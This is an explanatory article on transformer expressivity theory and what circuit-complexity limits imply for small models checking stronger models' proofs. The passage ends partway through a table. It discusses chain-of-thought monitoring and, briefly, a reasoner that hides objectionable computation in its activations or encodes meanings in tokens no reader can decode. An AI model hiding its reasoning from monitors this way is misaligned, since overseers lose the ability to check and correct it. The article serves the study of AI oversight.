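# What transformer expressivity theory implies for weak models checking stronger models' reasoning

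## What does it mean for a weak model to check a strong model's reasoning?

Transformer expressivity theory is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies which problems a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can solve. It works out how the answer depends on the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic and how much text the model may write before it answers. The results matter for AI safety because developers now use language models to check the work of other language models, and the checking model is often smaller and cheaper. A model that could never have solved a problem may still be able to tell a good solution from a bad one, but in some cases it provably cannot.

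Suppose a small model receives an olympiad problem, together with a long proof by a much larger model, and must accept the proof or reject it. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, set up this situation on a large scale. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the strongest models of that year, to solve 80 problems from recent competitions, and they kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematicians then spent over 500 hours marking each of the 1,860 steps right or wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, judged the same solutions, it scored 55.7%, where a coin toss scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 89.7%. (The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of flawed ones that it rejects.)

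We call the stronger model the reasoner and the weaker one the checker. The trace is the reasoner's chain of thought, the text it writes between the question and its answer. The proofs in *Hard2Verify* are tidy traces because the researchers asked for the step-by-step layout that a contestant would hand in.

### Verifying, simulating and catching errors

"Checking" covers at least three jobs. One is verifying a trace, which means deciding whether the argument is valid and the answer is right. Both need checking because models often reach a correct answer through a false step, and they also write many correct steps around a wrong one. In *Hard2Verify*, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's individual steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct from start to finish.

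A checker catches an error when it identifies the first false step, which is harder than rejecting the whole solution. When Pandit and colleagues scored verdicts on whole solutions, the open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B tied at 83.9%. When the models had to find the first error, the larger scored 64.0% and the smaller 46.1%. Scores were higher on whole solutions partly because a verdict of "flawed" counts as right even if the checker objected to a correct step.

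In principle, a checker that can do either of these two jobs can also do the other. A checker that reliably finds the first error can verify a trace by accepting it when it finds none. A reliable verifier can find the first error by judging the first step, then the first two steps, and so on until it rejects. Binary search takes fewer runs, about ten for a trace of a thousand steps, and it works because a trace with a false step stays false however many steps follow. Both methods require a verifier that can judge unfinished arguments.

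A checker can simulate the reasoner if, given the same problem, it would arrive at the same output itself. Verifying does not require this ability, since someone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying two large primes that they would never have found. Language models do not keep the two tasks fully separate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) describes two kinds of mistake that gpt-oss-120B made when judging olympiad proofs. In one case the model repeated the proof's invalid combination of inequalities and accepted it. In another the proof lacked a central justification, and the model invented one and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. Both times it was doing the reasoner's work. When a checker agrees with the reasoner because it made the same mistake, its agreement is no evidence that the reasoning is correct.

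### Completeness and soundness

A checker is complete if it accepts correct traces and sound if it rejects incorrect ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Both of these useless checkers have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Small models fail mostly on soundness, meaning that they accept flawed proofs, which is an especially serious failing in an overseer. Naik and colleagues compared four open models, of 20 to 122 billion parameters, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the open models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the two frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting good proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The weakest checkers in *Hard2Verify* marked nearly every step as correct, so they miss errors that look like mathematics.

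A verifier that succeeds on a sample of proofs is not necessarily sound in the strict sense. The mistakes in *Hard2Verify* and similar benchmarks come from models that were trying to be right. Soundness in the theory of proof systems is a stricter requirement, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies that theory's definition to language models. Under this definition, a prover (the reasoner's role) is checkable if some verifier meets two conditions. In these conditions, y(x) is the true answer to problem x, and z is a solution that ends in an answer.

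- Completeness: whenever the prover's answer equals y(x), the verifier accepts the prover's solution.
- Soundness: for every x, and for every z that ends in an answer other than y(x), the verifier rejects z.

The second condition covers every possible text, including texts that someone would write only to deceive. It also concerns only the answer. A checker of reasoning has to meet the stricter standard that *Hard2Verify* applies, under which a solution with one false step fails even if its final answer is correct.

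### How a transformer reads and writes

What a checker can do depends on how it processes text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard formal description. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. The vectors then go through a fixed stack of L layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per position.

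Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. Position i computes three vectors from its own: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The relevance of position j to position i is the score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ).

Position i then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In models that generate text, a mask limits the sum to position i and the positions before it. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector, so the old information remains along with the new.

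A forward pass is one run of the text through all L layers. The model then uses the final layer's vector at the last position to choose one new token, appends that token to the text, and runs again. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and a chain of thought is the text it produces before the answer.

A vector at layer 5 of a transformer depends only on vectors at layer 4, at its own position or earlier ones. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later positions, but not back to lower layers. Once it has passed through all L layers, it can only influence the choice of the next token, which enters at the bottom and passes through all L layers again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring AI systems on this fact. The written chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones, so any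 sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text at some point.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries forward less than 17 bits, while the vector it came from may consist of thousands of numbers. The model also carries forward information that isn't in the text, because each layer takes as input the hidden vectors that the layer below computed at earlier positions. Korbak and colleagues also caution that, although the argument guarantees that some of the working is in the text, a model might use its tokens with meanings that no reader can decode.

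### Three ways of being weaker

A checker may be weaker simply because it is smaller. Model names often include the parameter count (the "7B" in Qwen2.5-7B), but extra parameters can help in two different ways. More layers let a model take more sequential steps within a pass, while wider vectors and more attention heads let it do more in parallel. Much of the theory depends on the number of layers.

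A checker can also be weaker because it writes less. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), information takes at most L steps in one forward pass through a model with L layers, and depth grows only when the model writes a token and feeds it back in. A trace of T tokens thus allows roughly T × L steps. A 30-layer checker that writes 1,000 tokens of its own has about 30,000 steps available, while a 100-layer model that must give its verdict at once (a one-pass checker) has 100, however long the trace it reads. In this respect, the larger model can be the weaker one. Writing more also made judges more consistent in practice. When Naik and colleagues asked each judge the same question three times, every model gave the same verdict all three times more often when it had reasoned at greater length.

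Finally, a checker may have less information than the reasoner, because it usually gets only the reasoner's text and not its activations, the vectors inside its layers. This limit doesn't depend on the checker's ability, so it applies as much to a model checking a copy of itself as to a small model. If the reasoner did something objectionable in its activations while its text stayed innocent, a more capable checker reading the same text may not be any better at detecting it.

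In practice, weak models tend to have several of these weaknesses at once, but a theorem about one does not necessarily apply to another. For example, even if a proof shows that a model with too few layers cannot do some task, a shallow checker might still manage it by writing more.

### Circuits, size and depth

Theorists prove what a fixed stack of layers cannot do by comparing it with a simpler object, the Boolean circuit. This is a network of gates, without loops, that takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth counts the gates along the longest route through the circuit, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another.

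A circuit's depth depends on how many inputs each gate can take. To check whether any of 1,024 bits is 1, a circuit of two-input OR gates needs ten levels, each with half as many gates as the one before, while a single OR gate with 1,024 inputs needs only one level.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for every input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n. Theorists usually also require a simple procedure that generates the circuit for any n, because otherwise a family could have answers wired into it that no computer could work out.

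A transformer resembles a family of constant-depth circuits because a longer text adds positions, which makes the computation wider, but the number of layers stays at L. Theorems from the last few years formalize this resemblance by showing that one forward pass is in the class TC0 under realistic assumptions about numerical precision.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class collects the problems that some given amount of resources can solve. The classes that matter for transformers form a chain, in which each class contains the one before:

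AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE

| Class | Resources | An everyday problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that read any number of inputs | Is this name on the guest list? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n, with gates that read at most two inputs | After a long series of shuffles of five cups, which cup is where? |
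| L | A computer whose working memory grows only like log n, enough for a few bookmarks in the input | Can one drive from A to B if every road is two-way? |
| NL | The same, but the computer may guess, and a lucky guess counts | Can one drive from A to B if some streets are one-way? |
| P | Time polynomial in n | Can some mix of these foods meet every nutritional minimum within the budget? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Is there a school timetable without clashes? |
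| PSPACE | Memory polynomial in n, with no limit on time | Can the player to move force a win at Hex on a very large board? |

(The class L has nothing to do with the number of layers, for which the literature uses the same letter.)

Many results about transformers use the cup-shuffling task. Each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the last, but the task needs far fewer steps than there are shuffles, because two successive shuffles amount to one combined shuffle. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so reduce 1,024 shuffles to one in ten rounds. Ten is the base-2 logarithm of 1,024, and this logarithmic depth puts the task in NC1. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl et al., 2024) explains why most theorists think constant depth is not enough. The task is complete for NC1, so a constant-depth solution to it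 would yield constant-depth solutions to every problem in the class.

Many of these inclusions are only conjectured to be strict. Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute majority without majority gates. They have also proved that NL is smaller than PSPACE, so at least one of the last three inclusions is strict, but nobody knows which. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. TC0 ≠ NC1 was therefore also unproven, since a proof would have shown that TC0 ≠ P.

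The AI-written proofs of late 2026 have not changed this. The closest one separated VP from VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply instead of combining bits. In *VP ≠ VNP* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026), Lance Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but judged that its techniques are not strong enough to separate the traditional classes.

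NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. For example, a timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but it is easy to check a finished one for clashes. If the conjectures hold, a one-pass checker can compute far less than a polynomial-time checker.

### What an expressivity result is

An expressivity result covers every possible setting of a transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A positive result shows that some setting solves a task at every input length, and a negative result shows that no setting does.

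Anyone who has to rely on a checker can depend more on the negative results than on the positive ones. The negative results apply to every model of the given kind, and He and colleagues stress that their own bounds hold however a model was trained. A positive result shows only that some setting of the weights would make a good checker, and training may never find it. For example, Strobl and colleagues report that theorists have built transformers by hand that tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, but trained transformers have failed to learn this on strings of 2 to 50 bits.

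Most negative results concern inputs that grow without bound, so they do not establish the length at which a particular model will start to fail. Many also assume TC0 ≠ NC1 or a similar conjecture. They are usually worst-case results, which hold even if the model gets only one input wrong at each length. He et al. point out that a task can be out of reach in this sense even when a shallow circuit gets all but a vanishing fraction of inputs right.

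A poor score also doesn't prove that a model has reached an expressivity limit. Qwen3.5-35B reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5% on one of the proof collections that Naik and colleagues used. When they ran the same model twelve times on each proof, with eight different prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the twelve runs approved it, the score rose to 85.2% without changing the weights.

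## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

A one-pass checker can decide only what constant-depth circuits can decide. The gates those circuits need depend on how attention selects positions and how many bits the model uses for each number.

### Attention and precision

Working language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Theorists also study two simpler kinds. In unique hard attention, a position copies the value of the single position with the highest score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. In average hard attention, it takes the plain average of the values at all positions tied for the highest score.

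Precision is the number of bits in which the model stores each activation or score. In most of the theory it either stays constant or grows like log n, where n is the length of the text. A model needs roughly logarithmic precision to count its own input, since the numbers up to a million fit in 20 bits. Real models use a fixed number format, so their precision is constant. Many theorists still assume logarithmic precision because, as Strobl and colleagues explain, attention that spreads evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero in a fixed format once n is large enough. The assumption is also safe when proving what transformers can't compute, because it makes the model stronger than it really is.

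Kolaitis and Sengupta list three bounds on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. All three assume that the numbers of layers and attention heads stay fixed as the text grows.

| Attention | Precision | One pass stays within |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Any | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
| Average hard or softmax | Logarithmic | TC0 |

These bounds are theorems that don't depend on any unproved conjecture. The first bound is not exact, because Barceló and colleagues found problems in AC0 that no transformer with unique hard attention can solve. Li and colleagues showed that the other two are essentially exact if the vectors can grow with the length of the text. A real model's vectors have a fixed length, so it may be able to do less than its class allows.

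### From layers to gates

The proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then wire these circuits together. Most of them are easy to build because they work like lookup tables. A function of c·log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit with one AND gate for each input on which the function outputs 1, and a single OR gate on top, has polynomial size. At logarithmic precision, a vector of fixed length fits into that many bits. Lookup tables can therefore compute the token's vector, its query, key and value, the score of any two positions and the output of the feed-forward network. The full circuit needs a copy of each table for every position or pair of positions, but the copies work in parallel and add no depth.

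Attention is the difficult part to simulate with a circuit, since one position draws on all the others. With unique hard attention, AND gates are enough, because position j is selected if its score is higher than every other score, and the circuit can make all these comparisons at once. Unlimited precision doesn't help such a model much. With one attention head, a vector depends on at most two tokens and their positions after the first layer, and on at most 2ᴸ tokens and their positions after L layers. For a fixed L, a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to describe these tokens and positions.

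Softmax and average hard attention have to add n numbers and divide. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this, because a circuit that could average n bits could also tell whether more than half of them are 1, which is beyond these circuits. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can count the 1s exactly. For example, to test whether at least two of five bits are 1, a circuit takes the majority of those bits and two extra inputs fixed at 1. A majority of seven is four, so at least two of the original bits must be 1. Running such tests in parallel, one for each threshold from 1 to n, gives the exact count. Circuits with majority gates can also add n longer numbers and divide in constant depth, though the constructions are more intricate.

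If one layer takes 20 levels of gates, 100 layers take 2,000, however long the text is. Choosing the output token adds only a few levels, even when the model samples it at random. He et al. prove that a procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth circuit. A one-pass checker therefore stays in TC0 if it votes over twelve runs, or if someone pads its input with filler tokens, which add width but no depth.

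### Which strings can a single pass recognise?

A formal language is a set of strings, and a model recognises the language if it accepts exactly those strings. For some kinds of transformer, theorists know precisely which languages they can recognise.

Transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when they use unique hard attention with ties going to the most recent position, a mask that hides the current and later positions, and no position encodings. A language is star-free if a logical formula can define it using only which symbol is at each position and which of two positions comes first. For example, such a formula can express "every a comes before every b" or "no two a's are adjacent". Star-free languages exclude those that require counting in cycles, such as the set of strings with an even number of a's.

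Softmax attention at fixed precision is less expressive than masked hard attention. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) recounts Li and Cotterell's result that decoder-only models with floating-point numbers and no positional information recognise only some of the star-free languages, namely those that a finite automaton can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. Such models cannot recognise the pattern ababab…, which requires an automaton to go back and forth between two states, but masked hard attention can.

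Rounding is one reason for the weakness. Ahvonen and colleagues give the example of a small number format that has no 9 and rounds it to 8. In that format, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. If a model adds up 1s in this format, the total stops at 8 however many there are. A larger format only raises the number at which the total stops. As a result, the output of the encoder–decoder models they study, again without positional information, depends only on how many times each token occurs, up to some cap. Such a model can tell whether a text contains exactly five a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

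PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, is the standard example of a problem outside AC0. No transformer with unique hard attention or constant precision can recognise it in one pass at every length, and this too is proved outright. Such a transformer also does barely better than chance on long random strings, because the advantage of AC0 circuits over a coin toss shrinks almost exponentially with length. He et al. cite a bound by Johan Håstad that limits this advantage to at most 2 to the power −n/polylog(n) on random strings of n bits, where polylog(n) is some power of log n.

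A circuit with majority gates can easily compute PARITY by counting the 1s and looking up whether the count is odd. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that softmax transformers cannot recognise PARITY, but Chiang and Cholak then built two that do. Strobl and colleagues attribute the contradiction to different assumptions. Hahn assumed that small changes in the input to any part of the network cause only small changes in its output, and that the model's probabilities approach the correct ones as the text grows. Flipping one bit changes an average over n bits by only 1/n, so under the first assumption the difference between odd and even fades as n increases. Chiang and Cholak's first transformer gives the right answer with little confidence. The second is confident, but only because its normalisation step omits a small constant that real implementations include to keep the arithmetic stable. Such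 a delicate solution may be hard to find through training. In experiments by Delétang and colleagues, transformers learned majority but not PARITY.

Nested brackets also require counting. A string with one kind of bracket is balanced if no prefix contains more closing than opening brackets and the totals match at the end. Majority gates can check every prefix at once. Leftmost-hard attention, a form of unique hard attention that picks the first position when several tie, cannot recognize balanced strings with unlimited nesting. If the nesting has a maximum depth, the language of balanced strings is star-free. Yao and colleagues built transformers with logarithmic precision that handle any depth and several kinds of brackets.

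### Why shuffling is harder than sorting

TC0 contains tasks that seem to need many steps. To sort a list, a circuit can compare every pair of items at once, and each item's place in the sorted list is then one more than the number of smaller items. Multiplying two n-bit numbers means adding at most n shifted copies of one of them, which majority gates can also do in constant depth. Division is in TC0 too, although theorists did not prove this until 2001.

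Nobody has found a way to replace tracking shuffled cups with counting. The standard version of the task uses a group called A5. Five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, and A5 consists of the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps. The word problem for A5 is to find the combined effect of a list of these shuffles g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, which is the product g₁g₂⋯gₙ. A random guess is right one time in 60.

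In 1989 David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as any in NC1, by a method that turns every circuit of logarithmic depth into a list of shuffles. Let the shuffle that moves nothing stand for 0, and let a cycle through all five cups stand for 1. Suppose that a and b are shuffles that represent two bits in this way. To compute AND, carry out a, then b, then undo a, then undo b:

a · b · a⁻¹ · b⁻¹

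If either a or b moves nothing, the other shuffle and its reversal cancel out, and the result is 0. If both bits are 1, let a move the cups between places in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, and let b move them in the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. The four shuffles together then move the cups in the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. This is again a cycle through all five cups, so the result is 1.

Adding a shuffle that reverses the cycle computes NOT, because a 1 then leaves every cup in place and a 0 produces a cycle. Renumbering the cups turns any five-cup cycle into any other, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next. OR can be built from AND and NOT.

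An AND gate uses the lists for a and b twice each, so each level of the circuit makes the list up to four times as long. A circuit of depth 10 becomes at most 4¹⁰ shuffles, about a million. At depth c·log₂ n, the list has at most n²ᶜ entries, which is polynomial in n. Each entry depends on only one bit of the circuit's input, so writing the list down takes very little computation. This makes the A5 word problem complete for NC1. The problem lies outside TC0 exactly if TC0 and NC1 differ. If they do, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision gets at least one list wrong at infinitely many list lengths.

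The construction works only for some groups. If the order of operations makes no difference, as with adding minutes on a clock, a · b · a⁻¹ · b⁻¹ always cancels out, so it can't act as an AND gate. The order does matter with four cups, but everything cancels once the construction is nested a few levels deep. Groups in which this happens are called solvable, and Barrington and Thérien proved that the word problems of solvable groups are in TC0. So a single pass can in principle keep track of any number of shuffles of four cups, but probably not of five.

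### The ceiling of a task

Barrington's result concerns the worst case. What matters in practice is how often a single pass has to fail, and He and colleagues measure this with the ceiling of a task, the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach. For circuits of depth at most d and size at most nˢ, it is

shallowₙ(d, s) = sup Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)],

where the supremum runs over all such circuits C, x is a random input of length n, r is a string of random bits for the circuit to use, and y(x) is the right answer. The definition fixes d and s in advance because a big enough circuit could simply store the answer to every input of one given length.

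They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no constant-depth circuit family solves it on every input.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so that every such circuit fails on a fixed share of long inputs.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling is no higher than guessing, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

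The A5 word problem with random shuffles is maximally serial if a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 holds, in which circuits must fail at all large lengths n. For every constant k, a constant-depth circuit then reaches an accuracy of at most 1/60 + n⁻ᵏ once n is large enough. Under the usual conjecture, the bound still holds at infinitely many lengths.

The proof turns any circuit that does noticeably better than guessing into one that is always right. Take an arbitrary list, draw random shuffles h₀, h₁, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ. Each h in the middle cancels with its inverse, so the product of the new list is h₀⁻¹ · y · hₙ, where y is the answer to the original list. The new list is completely random, whatever the original was. The circuit therefore has its usual chance of success on it, and removing h₀⁻¹ and hₙ from the output gives a guess at y. Repeating this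 in parallel with fresh shuffles gives many guesses. How often each kind of error occurs depends only on the circuit, so one can record these frequencies in advance and use them to find the one value of y that fits the guesses. All this adds only constant depth, so a slight edge over guessing would put the A5 word problem in TC0.

The last step fails for the group S5, which contains all 120 shuffles of five cups. A circuit can narrow the answer to one half of the group by counting how many shuffles in the list require an odd number of swaps. The ceiling for S5 is therefore 1/60, twice the guessing rate of 1/120. He and colleagues call such partial solutions shortcuts. If a circuit can narrow the answer to m candidates, the ceiling is at least 1/m.

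The degree of seriality also depends on how often each input occurs. If nearly all the lists contain at most three shuffles that move anything, a circuit can find those shuffles and multiply them, and the ceiling for A5 rises almost to 1. The task is still inherently serial, because the few remaining lists are as hard as before. A one-pass checker could do very well on such a benchmark and still fail on inputs chosen to defeat it.

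He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of up to 128 elements. When models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on A5 fell to chance, as the theory predicts, though deeper models stayed accurate on longer lists. They were always right on addition modulo 60, which requires only counting. On a third group of 60 elements, which is solvable but not commutative, they got only a quarter of the answers right, although a perfect score was possible. They had learned only the part of the solution that can be done by counting.

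Large models also failed at the A5 task. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were given the task in words, with lists of 4 to 16 rotations of an object, and none got more than 3% right without written reasoning. The ceiling cannot explain these scores, because the models did equally badly on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 1.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

With constant precision, the failure on PARITY is a theorem. With logarithmic precision, most of the interesting negative results are conditional.

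| Task | One pass at logarithmic precision |
|---|---|
| Sorting, multiplication, division, PARITY | Possible with wide enough vectors |
| Multiplying out shuffles of five cups; evaluating a true-or-false formula | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding out whether two places are connected by two-way roads | Impossible if NC1 ≠ L |
| Finding out whether a given grammar allows a given sentence | Impossible if L ≠ P |
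| Computing the permanent of a matrix (the determinant without its minus signs) | Impossible |
| Deciding who wins at Hex on a board of any size | Impossible |

The results in the last two rows don't depend on a conjecture, because a simple procedure can generate the circuits that simulate a transformer. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that constant-depth circuits of this kind cannot compute the permanent. They cannot solve Hex either, because they can only solve problems in L, which is smaller than PSPACE, and Hex is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. But these tasks are so hard that the results have little bearing on a checker's everyday work. Nobody has proved that any problem in P is outside TC0.

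Theorists also did not seem close to a proof in mid-2026. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no explicit problem was known to be hard for TC0 circuits beyond a small constant depth, and no strong lower bounds were known even at depth three. One obstacle is the natural proofs barrier. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that the usual ways of proving such lower bounds would also break widely used kinds of cryptography.

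He and colleagues still described TC0 versus NC1 as open in September. The wave of AI proofs began a few weeks later, and in October OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof that random choices do not enlarge the class L. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that none of these results brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the November proofs that VP ≠ VNP probably get around the natural proofs barrier. However, *Computational Complexity* explains that the result does not imply even its own Boolean counterpart, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones.

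One AI result does concern Boolean circuits. On 24 November OpenAI determined how fast matrices can be multiplied, and its proof includes a lower bound for element distinctness, the task of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extended the bound to ordinary circuits with two-input gates, showing that they need more gates than any fixed multiple of the input length. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require a bound larger than every polynomial. It would also require a different task, because a constant-depth circuit can easily decide element distinctness by comparing all pairs of items at once.

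Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. After the matrix multiplication result, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof was "not far". Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (*Computational Complexity*, 2026), does not expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because he sees no good approach to the problem. Even a proof could leave the limits on a single pass conditional, since P ≠ NP is compatible with TC0 = P.

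The events of 2026 also give some reason to doubt conjectures that most theorists believe. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to find a solution to a logical formula. The refutation showed that a family of problems is easier than expected, and a proof that TC0 = NC1 would do the same for another family. If TC0 = NC1, some transformer with logarithmic precision and wide enough vectors could multiply out shuffles of five cups in a single pass, and the ceiling for A5 would be 1. The PARITY bound for constant precision would still hold.

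## How much does writing out its reasoning add to a model's power?

Each token a model writes gives it another pass through its layers. How much power this adds depends on how the reasoning trace grows with n, the length of the problem.

### From a few tokens to unlimited ones

Kolaitis and Sengupta list the main results for models with a fixed number of layers. Most of these results assume logarithmic precision and average hard attention.

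| Length of the trace | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside AC0 at constant precision, nothing outside TC0 at logarithmic precision |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a computer can solve |

A trace of logarithmic length adds little because a circuit can try every possible trace at once. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, give the argument for a model that always writes its most likely token. If the vocabulary has two tokens and the trace has 20, there are 2²⁰ possible traces, about a million, and the circuit contains a copy of the model's computation for each. Each copy checks, at all 20 positions in parallel, whether the model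 would write that token after the ones before it. Exactly one trace passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. A trace of c·log₂ n tokens requires nᶜ copies, which is polynomial, and adds only a constant to the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, had shown only that such models stay within the class L, and they knew of no concrete problem for which so short a trace would help.

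A linear trace is enough to recognise every regular language, that is, any language a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one left-to-right reading. For example, a model can track shuffled cups by writing down the effect of the first shuffle, then the combined effect of the first two, and so on. Each new token depends only on the previous token and the next shuffle, so for the 60 shuffles of A5 the model needs a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, which a feed-forward network can store. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no single pass can do this for lists of every length. At constant precision, the gain can be proved without that assumption, because a linear trace of running parities solves PARITY and a single pass provably cannot.

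Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine shuffles of five objects. When the models did not write out a trace, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a trace, even models with few layers succeeded. To test whether the intermediate results helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained another set of models to predict the same results without feeding the predictions back in. These models did not solve the task well.

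A model with a linear trace can't solve every problem in P, because it is limited to roughly n² time. It could recognise every context-free language (the kind whose grammar allows phrases inside phrases) only if parsing took about n² steps. The best known parsing methods take about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n²·²⁵ steps according to OpenAI's November result.

With polynomially many tokens, the model can solve every problem in P, including deciding whether a given grammar allows a given sentence, which no single pass can do if L ≠ P. It still cannot solve Hex on boards of arbitrary size unless P = PSPACE. Li and colleagues reach a similar result with circuits. Their model writes the value of one gate per token, so T tokens are enough to evaluate a circuit of T gates, however deep. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, and the position vectors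 store the wiring. Because the wiring can differ for each input length, these models can solve slightly more than P.

### Tokens and computing time

Merrill and Sabharwal compare traces with the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head positioned at one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, it reads the symbol under its head, and a table of rules determines from that symbol and the current state which symbol it writes there, which way the head moves and which state it enters next.

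Let TIME(r(n)) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about r(n) steps, and let CoT(r(n)) be those that a transformer can solve with about r(n) tokens of reasoning. In the notation of Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, who also prove that longer traces solve strictly more problems, the bound is

TIME(r(n)) ⊆ CoT(r(n)) ⊆ TIME(r(n)² + n²),

where the right-hand side leaves out logarithmic factors.

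The right-hand inclusion comes from counting operations. To read n tokens and write r(n) more, a transformer makes n + r(n) passes, and in each pass attention compares the current position with at most n + r(n) others. A Turing machine can do these comparisons one at a time. Each involves only numbers of logarithmic length, so simulating them multiplies the total by only logarithmic factors. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 makes at most 2,000² = 4 million comparisons per attention head. Merrill and Sabharwal also bound the memory at about r(n) + log n cells, since a machine can store the trace and recompute everything else as needed.

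The left-hand inclusion says that one token is enough for each step of a Turing machine.

### How a trace simulates a computer

In the simulation, each token records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. To write the next token, the transformer needs the current state and the symbol under the head. The last token contains the state. The symbol is harder to find, because the tape itself appears nowhere in the text. The model reconstructs the one cell it needs:

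1. It adds up all the head movements so far, which gives the current cell.
2. It finds the most recent token for which the head was on that cell.
3. It reads off the symbol that this token wrote. If the head has never been there, the symbol comes from the input, or the cell is blank.

A feed-forward network then looks up the rule for this state and symbol, and the model writes the next token.

For example, a machine can check whether brackets match by switching between two states, "seek" and "match". Its head starts on cell 1 in "seek" and moves right until it finds a closing bracket, which it replaces with an X before switching to "match". It then moves left to the nearest opening bracket, replaces that with an X, and returns to "seek". When it reaches a blank cell, it turns back to check that no opening bracket remains.

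| Token | Sum of earlier moves | Cell | Last visit | Symbol read | The token records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
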